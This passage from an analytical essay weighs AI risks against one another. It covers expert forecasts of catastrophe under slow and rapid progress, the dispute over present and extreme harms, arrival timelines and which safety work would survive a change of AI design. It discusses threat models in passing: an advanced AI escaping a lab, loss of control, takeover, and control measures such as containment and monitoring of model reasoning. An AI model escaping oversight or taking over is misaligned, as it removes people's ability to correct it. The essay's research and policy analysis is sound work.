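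The panel's figure is the better guide to the chance of a large, identifiable disaster, since people could agree afterwards on whether the event had happened. It is a poor guide to the very worst outcomes, because 50 deaths is about the toll of one bad train crash. The panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% or less, whether AI progressed slowly or rapidly. The Delphi study is more useful for slow or political harms, which the panel's event mostly leaves out.

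The threshold also affects which risks rank highest. The panel's forecasters most often expected their event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, while transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. Ordinary malfunctions can easily kill 50 people but are much less likely to kill a million, which may be why weapons rank so high in the Delphi study.

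The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. This comparison is fair if catastrophe means a million deaths, but less convincing if it means $100 billion of losses spread over five years and the whole world, because other industries cause losses that large without anyone calling them a catastrophe.

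### Present harms or extreme ones

Many people who work on discrimination, fraud or job losses think talk of extinction distracts from those problems, while many who work on extinction risk think society is preparing for the wrong disaster. The Associated Press article *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) reports that the argument over extreme scenarios grew more heated after several executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons.

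The case for putting present harms first rests mainly on evidence. People are already being harmed, and a regulator can check whether a rule has helped them. One of the Delphi experts pointed out that biased AI already influences decisions about recruitment, insurance and loans. But nobody can check an estimate of a 1% chance of human extinction, and a small change in that estimate can reorder the whole list of priorities. The moral argument is that people who are suffering now are owed help even while the probabilities are in dispute.

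Those who put extreme harms first reply that the evidence will arrive too late. Society usually makes technology safer by learning from accidents, and it can't learn from one that nobody survives. They also argue that more people push back against ordinary harms. Someone wrongly rejected by a bank's software can complain, sue or vote, but the victims of a future disaster can't do so in advance, and many of them may not have been born yet.

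The two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about priorities. They would also have to agree on how much weight to give a probability based on judgement alone, and how much worse it is to lose future generations as well as the people alive at the time. The first question has become somewhat easier for risks such as cyberattacks, where test results and real incidents now provide evidence, but it remains very hard for loss of control.

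Researchers can test the charge that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, they involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants remained highly concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings about the future. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

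*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, arguing that concern about one danger from AI usually strengthens concern about others. That is plausible, since someone who has seen AI fail at a simple job may find it easier to imagine AI failing at an important one. But even without this stronger claim, the experiments are evidence against the charge of distraction, at least for public opinion.

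They are less informative about how money and time are divided, because a regulator has to split its inspectors between risks even if people can worry about both at once. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* argues that policymakers respond quickly to cybersecurity, misuse and national security, and much more slowly to fairness, jobs and concentrated power. Its main example is an American executive order on early government access to advanced models, which followed alarm about the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This gives some support to the charge that extreme risks draw attention away from present harms, but hacking is a present harm as well as a possible route to an extreme one. The government may have been responding to a security threat that officials already knew how to handle, rather than to a fear of extinction.

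There is also little sign that attention to present harms crowds out concern about extreme ones. Talking about present harms may even be the better way to win public support for action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. Their tests of messages on 1,063 people support their conclusion that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This is evidence about what persuades people, so it doesn't show which danger is larger.

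Some safeguards reduce both kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues note that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so protecting the model can reduce all three. Better security against theft would keep a model away from both fraudsters and terrorists, and mandatory reporting of serious incidents would reveal both biased decisions and early signs of lost control.

Other measures address almost entirely separate risks. Auditing recruitment software for bias helps protect job applicants from being wrongly rejected, while stronger containment reduces the chance that an advanced AI escapes a laboratory. A funder choosing between them has to compare what an extra million dollars would achieve in each case. The funder can judge the audit mostly from past results. For containment, the funder has to estimate how likely an escape is, how bad it would be and how much the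 money would reduce the danger, and an error in any of these estimates could reverse the decision.

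## How arrival dates and changes of method shift the weights

A funder choosing between auditing recruitment software and containing advanced AI also has to consider when advanced AI will arrive and how it will work. If it arrives in three years, there is little time to train researchers or pass laws. If it works very differently from today's language models, some of the safety work done on those models will be wasted.

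### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely various harms would be under slow and under rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of it.

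| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

Rapid progress multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by at least five, but cybercrime losses by only one and a half. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts expect them to more than double by 2031 even if progress is slow. Someone who comes to expect faster progress should therefore worry more about both and give extreme risks a larger share of their attention.

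Under rapid progress, the experts spread the 10% risk from AI over the century, with only one percentage point falling before the end of 2030 and five after 2050. The risk from other sources, such as natural pandemics, changes little between the scenarios. Under rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5% for everything except AI. Under slow progress, AI's 2% is 30% of the total risk, so the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. Subtracting medians is only approximate, and some forecasters doubted that anyone could separate AI from the other causes, since it could play a part in almost any future war or pandemic.

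The panel also forecast how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now, and the median expert expects the number to stay about the same when no scenario is assumed. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies will become authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least three will. Forecasters who expected more backsliding argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Losing two large democracies would kill far fewer people than a catastrophe, but the experts consider it much more likely, and it could be very hard to reverse.

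### An example with two scenarios

To get an overall risk from these forecasts, we need the chance of rapid progress, q. If slow progress is the only alternative, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is:

risk = 10q + 2(1 − q) percent

| Chance of rapid progress (q) | Risk by 2100 | Part of the risk that comes from the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 6.0% | 83% |

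The values of q are illustrative. The combined forecast gave a 13% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2031. The rapid scenario has an earlier deadline and includes physical work, so q = 0.1 fits that forecast best. But at q = 0.2, the rapid scenario accounts for more than half of the risk, even though the slow scenario is four times as likely.

The formula leaves out the institute's moderate scenario, which lies between the other two. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argued that in an earlier survey even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected less progress than that had no scenario to choose. The slow scenario also describes the world only up to 2030. AI progress could speed up after that, so the 2% does not measure the risk in a world where AI remains an assistant for the rest of the century.

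The formula also doesn't show how much people disagree about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which specialists worried about AI put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by 2100 at 20%. A sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, and the participants expected learning the answer to one of their best short-term questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the risk by two-thirds, while switching from the sceptics' estimate to the worried group's multiplies it by about 167.

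### Why the gap doesn't measure the effect of speed

Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%, because a world with slow progress probably differs from one with rapid progress in other ways. Governments might have agreed to limit AI, and the same agreement might have made it safer. Or the methods might have stopped improving, so that AI is weaker as well as later. Rapid progress might come with fierce competition, which would be dangerous even if progress were slow.

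The cybercrime forecasts are a small example of the problem. The median expert expected losses in 2026 of $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. Faster progress in 2028 or 2029 couldn't raise losses in 2026, and the year was almost half over when the survey closed in June. The experts may have taken rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already more useful to criminals than they had thought.

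Speed could still cause some of the danger. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, though some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. To estimate what a slowdown would achieve, the panel would have to forecast the risk with and without a specific policy, such as a two-year pause. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of question because decision-makers need to know what difference their choices would make.

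### Which risks matter more with early or late arrival

How an arrival date affects a risk depends on what triggers the harm. Criminals can already commit fraud with today's AI. Losing control of AI, or a small group using it to seize power, becomes more likely once AI automates AI research, because AI's abilities could then improve faster than the safeguards. Mass unemployment and failures in critical infrastructure depend on businesses and governments using AI widely.

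The table gives a rough judgement of how much of today's effort each kind of risk deserves if powerful AI arrives 3, 8 or 15 years from now.

| Trigger | 3 years (end of 2029) | 8 years (end of 2034) | 15 years (end of 2041) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of present AI | Smaller share, as losses have little time to add up | Larger share | Largest share, as losses add up for 15 years |
| Automated AI research | Largest share, using safeguards that already exist or nearly do | Large share, with time for new research and laws | Smaller share, mostly for work that takes years |
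| Wide deployment | Smaller share at first, but job losses could follow suddenly | Larger share | Largest share, as weaker AI spreads through the economy |

Cybercrime shows how much the waiting time matters. Under the panel's slow-progress forecast, Americans would report losses of roughly $100 billion from 2027 to 2029. If losses kept growing after 2031 at the 2028 to 2031 forecast rate of about 9.5% a year, the total from 2027 to 2041 would be nearly $1 trillion. AI would cause only part of this, but a defence that works from the start would prevent almost ten times as much loss over the full 15 years as over the first three.

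Early arrival doesn't increase every extreme risk either. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its two authors each guessed what could go wrong even if AI itself doesn't take over.

| Chance over about a century | Automation in 2027 | In 2035 | In 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
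| Fewer than 20 people control nearly all resources | 20–24% | 14–20% | 20–25% |
| Other catastrophes, mainly war and bioweapons | 1.5–3% | 3–4% | 4.5–5% |

If automation comes in 2027, the main danger of concentrated power is that one American company or government suddenly pulls far ahead. By 2045 China is more likely to lead, and the authors think extreme concentration of power would be more likely there. Later dates also raise the risk of other catastrophes because more people gain access to dangerous abilities and the world waits longer for protections that more advanced AI might provide. The authors admit they could easily have ranked the three dates differently on another day. Still, their reasons show that biological misuse, like fraud, can deserve more attention if powerful AI is far away.

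### Giving early arrival more weight than its probability

Many people who work on AI safety argue for concentrating on early arrival even if it is unlikely. They would have less time to prepare, and fewer people would have worked on the problem, so each extra person could make more difference. On this view, the weight of each period is its probability multiplied by how much a unit of effort would achieve if AI arrived then. The example below takes its probabilities from the combined forecast and uses illustrative figures for the effect of effort.

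| Powerful AI arrives | Probability | Effect of a unit of effort | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2031 | 13% | 3 | 40% |
| 2032–2036 | 19% | 2 | 39% |
| 2037–2041 | 20% | 1 | 21% |

Arrival by 2031 accounts for a quarter of the probability of arrival by 2041 but gets 40% of the weight. That weight depends on a guess that effort achieves three times as much if AI arrives early, and people dispute that guess.

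Forethought points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. It guesses that a future without takeover would be 30–50% better with automation in 2035 than in 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Experienced researchers who can start immediately might manage that. Donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and their resources can grow in the meantime. A budget growing by 15% a year, within the range Forethought gives for the past growth of the effective altruism community, would triple in eight years.

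In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that governments and academics should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. But he worries that the people already working on AI risk are focusing too much on that possibility and neglecting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving sooner. The book therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value, although work on neglected problems today might still do more good.

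Warnings about early dates can also damage credibility. Ord notes that academics may name a year as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. In a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that he discusses, 2028 was the most likely year, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. A prediction of "AGI by 2028" based on that forecast would have a 73% chance of being wrong. If powerful AI then came in 2035, the people who had given the warning might have lost the influence they needed. This risk is a good reason to publish the whole range of dates, but it doesn't justify hiding a real chance of early arrival.

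A commenter on *Broad Timelines* wrote that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. That seems true of a better method of monitoring agents, which researchers can keep improving for as long as agents exist, but not of an emergency law written around today's leading companies.

### Preparing without knowing the date

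The usual argument for preparing early is that preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending, because the harms of too much caution are spread out and hard to see. Rules can favour big companies that can afford to comply, hold back the use of AI in defence and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people don't pursue as a result.

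Suppose a set of safety rules costs $1 billion to run and would prevent $10 billion of harm if powerful AI arrived by 2031. The rules are worth having if the chance of arrival by then is above 10%, so a 13% chance is enough. But if the rules also prevented $2 billion of useful innovation, the chance would have to be above 30%, and 13% would no longer be enough. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how an easily overlooked cost can reverse the decision.

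Sarma and colleagues therefore give priority to policies that would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived. Governments can hire technical experts, build the capacity to test AI systems, track trends and set up forums for international coordination. Other policies should follow different signals:

- Security measures should respond to what AI can do, before companies release it, and should assume the earlier of the plausible dates.
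- Support for research, training and infrastructure should continue steadily, because stopping and starting wastes money.
- Help for workers can expand as job losses appear in the data, but governments need to set up the unemployment insurance and retraining programmes years earlier.

They also suggest concrete signs that should make planners reconsider late dates, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. Recent models can reportedly finish tasks of about a working week, which suggests the first sign is fairly close. But Sarma and colleagues advise against tying automatic responses to such signs. AI has passed many thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy much.

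Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, recommend making resilience the main aim of AI policy. They want society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from, instead of relying on a few companies to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else. That means reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, helping defenders use AI and strengthening institutions such as the press. A hospital with good backups and a tested way of working without computers will cope better with a cyberattack, whether or not the attacker used AI.

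Most of this policy makes sense whenever powerful AI arrives. It overlaps a lot with the advice from Sarma and colleagues, who cite the same two researchers on the practical barriers attackers face. Resilience is especially good against misuse and failures during deployment, where people can learn from small incidents, but it is much weaker against a disaster too sudden or permanent to recover from.

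The most disputed part of the resilience policy is Narayanan and Kapoor's support for competition and openly available models, which give defenders better tools and prevent a few companies from controlling AI. They accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. So people who expect early automation of AI research can support most of the policy and still reject open release of the most capable models.

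### If the methods change

Most technical safety work assumes that powerful AI will resemble today's systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, states this assumption openly. It defines current methods broadly, as learning and search that improve with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. It argues that these inputs could keep growing at past rates until 2030, and that any rival method would start far behind in money and expertise.

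Google DeepMind's plan assumes that current methods will keep producing progress. According to the plan, if that progress stalled, much of the safety research would lose its relevance, but the danger would shrink too. If a different method replaced the current ones, much of the plan would no longer be appropriate, and Google DeepMind would have to rethink its approach from the start.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a different method to replace today's. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack a fairly simple learning method that the human brain has. The same basic brain design let people invent farming, science and rockets, though evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these. He thinks that once researchers find the method, they could train a human-level system with about the computing power of one gaming graphics card. He estimates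 that going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take at most two years and perhaps no more than 30 person-years of research.

Byrnes argues that a brain-like system's abilities would jump suddenly because of how it would learn. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look unimpressive until it was almost as capable as a person. By then it would have solved the hardest problems, and developers could improve it further by making it larger and faster or running many copies. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it.

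The brain is good evidence that a more efficient learning method is possible, but much weaker evidence that a small team could go from an obscure experiment to superintelligence before anyone noticed. The transformer and reasoning training both took a year or more to spread, and both needed large data centres before their strengths were clear. AlphaZero could practise millions of times because games have fixed rules and a clear winner, but a system learning to run a company can't practise that way.

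Language models have also done better than Byrnes expected. In early 2026, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he withdrew his earlier claim that they would "plateau", though he still thinks they will never match the brain in some respects. He had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have a simple solution nobody had found. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, which is hard to reconcile with his view that language models will remain ordinary research tools. But this progress doesn't make a change of method less likely, because AI that is good at research could help find the new method sooner.

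A change of method is more likely to matter if powerful AI arrives late. In the three-route example, before the allowances for model error and delays, present methods produce about 90% of the arrivals by the end of 2031 but only about 30% of those from 2037 to 2041. The other 70% of the later arrivals can't all be counted toward Byrnes's scenario, because the additions in that example may be modest. If powerful AI arrives early, safety researchers will have less time but will probably be dealing with a familiar kind of system. Forethought suggests that today's systems may be unusually safe because they learn about human values from human text, unlike a system trained from scratch to win strategy games.

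### Which safety work would carry over

| Safety work | If developers gradually add to today's methods | If Byrnes is right |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to help people judge an AI's actions | Useful, with new training | Doubtful, as weaker AI would have to judge a far stronger one |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | Useful only while models reason in text | Probably useless |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Useful, with repeated tests if AI keeps learning | Limited, as AI could learn a skill after the test |
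| Isolating AI and limiting its access | Useful | Useful early on, if developers prepare before the system looks dangerous |
| Having one generation of AI help make the next safe | Useful if the first is trustworthy | Probably too slow |
| Tracking chips and data centres | Useful | Little use, as tens of thousands of groups could train the system |
| Studying which rewards produce good motives | Useful | More important than now |
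| Government expertise and incident reporting | Useful | Useful for preparation, but too slow once the jump begins |

The entries are judgements based on Google DeepMind's plan and Byrnes's argument. Going by them, how suddenly AI improves seems to matter more than whether its design is new. A brain-like system might fit Google DeepMind's broad definition of current methods, because it would learn and search, but it would break the plan's separate assumption that AI's abilities won't jump while computing power and research effort grow steadily. If a new design instead improved over five years in large data centres, researchers could adapt most of their tools to it.

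Sarma and colleagues consider government expertise, testing capacity and international forums durable because they don't depend on a particular technical design. Chip tracking is a riskier investment, since it would work very well if powerful AI needed enormous data centres but hardly at all if it needed only one graphics card.

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. If that is roughly right, a funder who gives his scenario only a 5% or 10% chance could still reasonably support a few more researchers who study how other kinds of learning systems acquire their goals. Byrnes studies how the brain's reward system makes people care about one another, and hopes to learn how to build something similar into AI. That research can start long before anyone builds a brain-like system, and in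 his scenario there would be almost no time to do it afterwards.
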